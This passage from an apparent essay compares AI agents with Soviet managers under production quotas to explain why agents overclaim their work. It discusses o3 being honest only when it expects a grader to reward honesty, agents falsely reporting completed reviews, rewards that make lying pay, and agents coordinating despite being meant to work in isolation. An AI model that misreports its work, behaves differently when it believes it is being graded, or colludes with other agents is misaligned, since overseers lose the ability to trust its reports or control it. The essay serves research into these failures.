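The o3 results suggest a problem with all these remedies. A model may learn to be honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. Developers therefore also need to check reports from ordinary work, where nothing indicates that a grader is involved.

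### Comparing AI agents with managers under quotas

Economists and AI researchers both use Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, to describe such problems. It is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Other comparisons in AI research concern individuals. Lang and colleagues liken overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work, leaving no time to discuss next steps. Barak and colleagues liken confessions to an anonymous tip line.

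The comparison with production quotas holds better on some points than on others.

| Point of comparison | Managers and officials | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim | Cheap, but large claims needed more helpers | Cheap at any size |
| Checking a claim | Someone had to weigh, count or visit | Someone has to read a long record or redo the work |
| Relaying claims | Officials often added to the figures they received | AI agents can repeat subagents' claims unchecked |
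| Reward | Bonuses, honours and promotion | Scores during training |
| Fear | Dismissal, prison or worse | No known equivalent |
| Personal ties | Often built over many years | No equivalent |
| Records | Often false, incomplete or secret | Usually a full trajectory |
| Repeating the events | Impossible | Usually possible |

An AI agent can overstate its work just by writing a different sentence, while a Soviet factory that delivered too little steel needed a buyer to sign for the rest. This may be why agents overclaimed about as often after reading very little as after nearly completing a review. The ratchet effect also has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, because claiming to have finished one review does not raise the target for the next.

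AI training can also use thresholds like those in Soviet quotas. A Soviet director who met 99 percent of the quota lost the bonus, and an AI agent in Ghosh's tasks gets no reward unless it meets every requirement. An all-or-nothing reward works only if the check is reliable. If a false report could pass, this kind of reward would make lying more attractive than partial credit would.

The reward comes at a different time in AI training than under a quota. A director falsified a report to get this month's bonus, so abolishing the bonus could have changed the next report. An AI agent working for a user usually gets no reward for its report. Its behaviour comes largely from earlier training, so changing it may require new training. The late version of o3 was closer to an official who tries to please a superior, since it changed its behaviour when the grader's supposed wishes changed.

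Riazan's leaders had no way to hold Khrushchev to his promise that they could safely admit a shortfall, but in confession training, developers can keep a similar promise automatically by never using the confession to score the answer.

Larionov's circle in Riazan depended on people who had worked together for years. AI agents have no such history, but copies of one model have the same training, so a copy that checks another's work may make the same mistakes. Agents can also collude without personal ties. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another.

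Historians cannot rerun 1959 in Riazan with a smaller pledge to see how officials would have behaved, but researchers can run this kind of experiment on AI agents. Smyth and colleagues, for example, could run the same reviews with and without subagents.

History can therefore help researchers choose what to test, such as whether false reports become rarer when a customer can check the result independently, but it can't show how often AI agents overclaim or why. A Soviet manager who inflated a report usually knew it was false and did it because he was rewarded for it. The two cases share an important cause if graders have rewarded AI agents for false reports, but only the result if training never distinguished doing the work from reporting it. The experiment with three copies of a model would also help determine which explanation is right.
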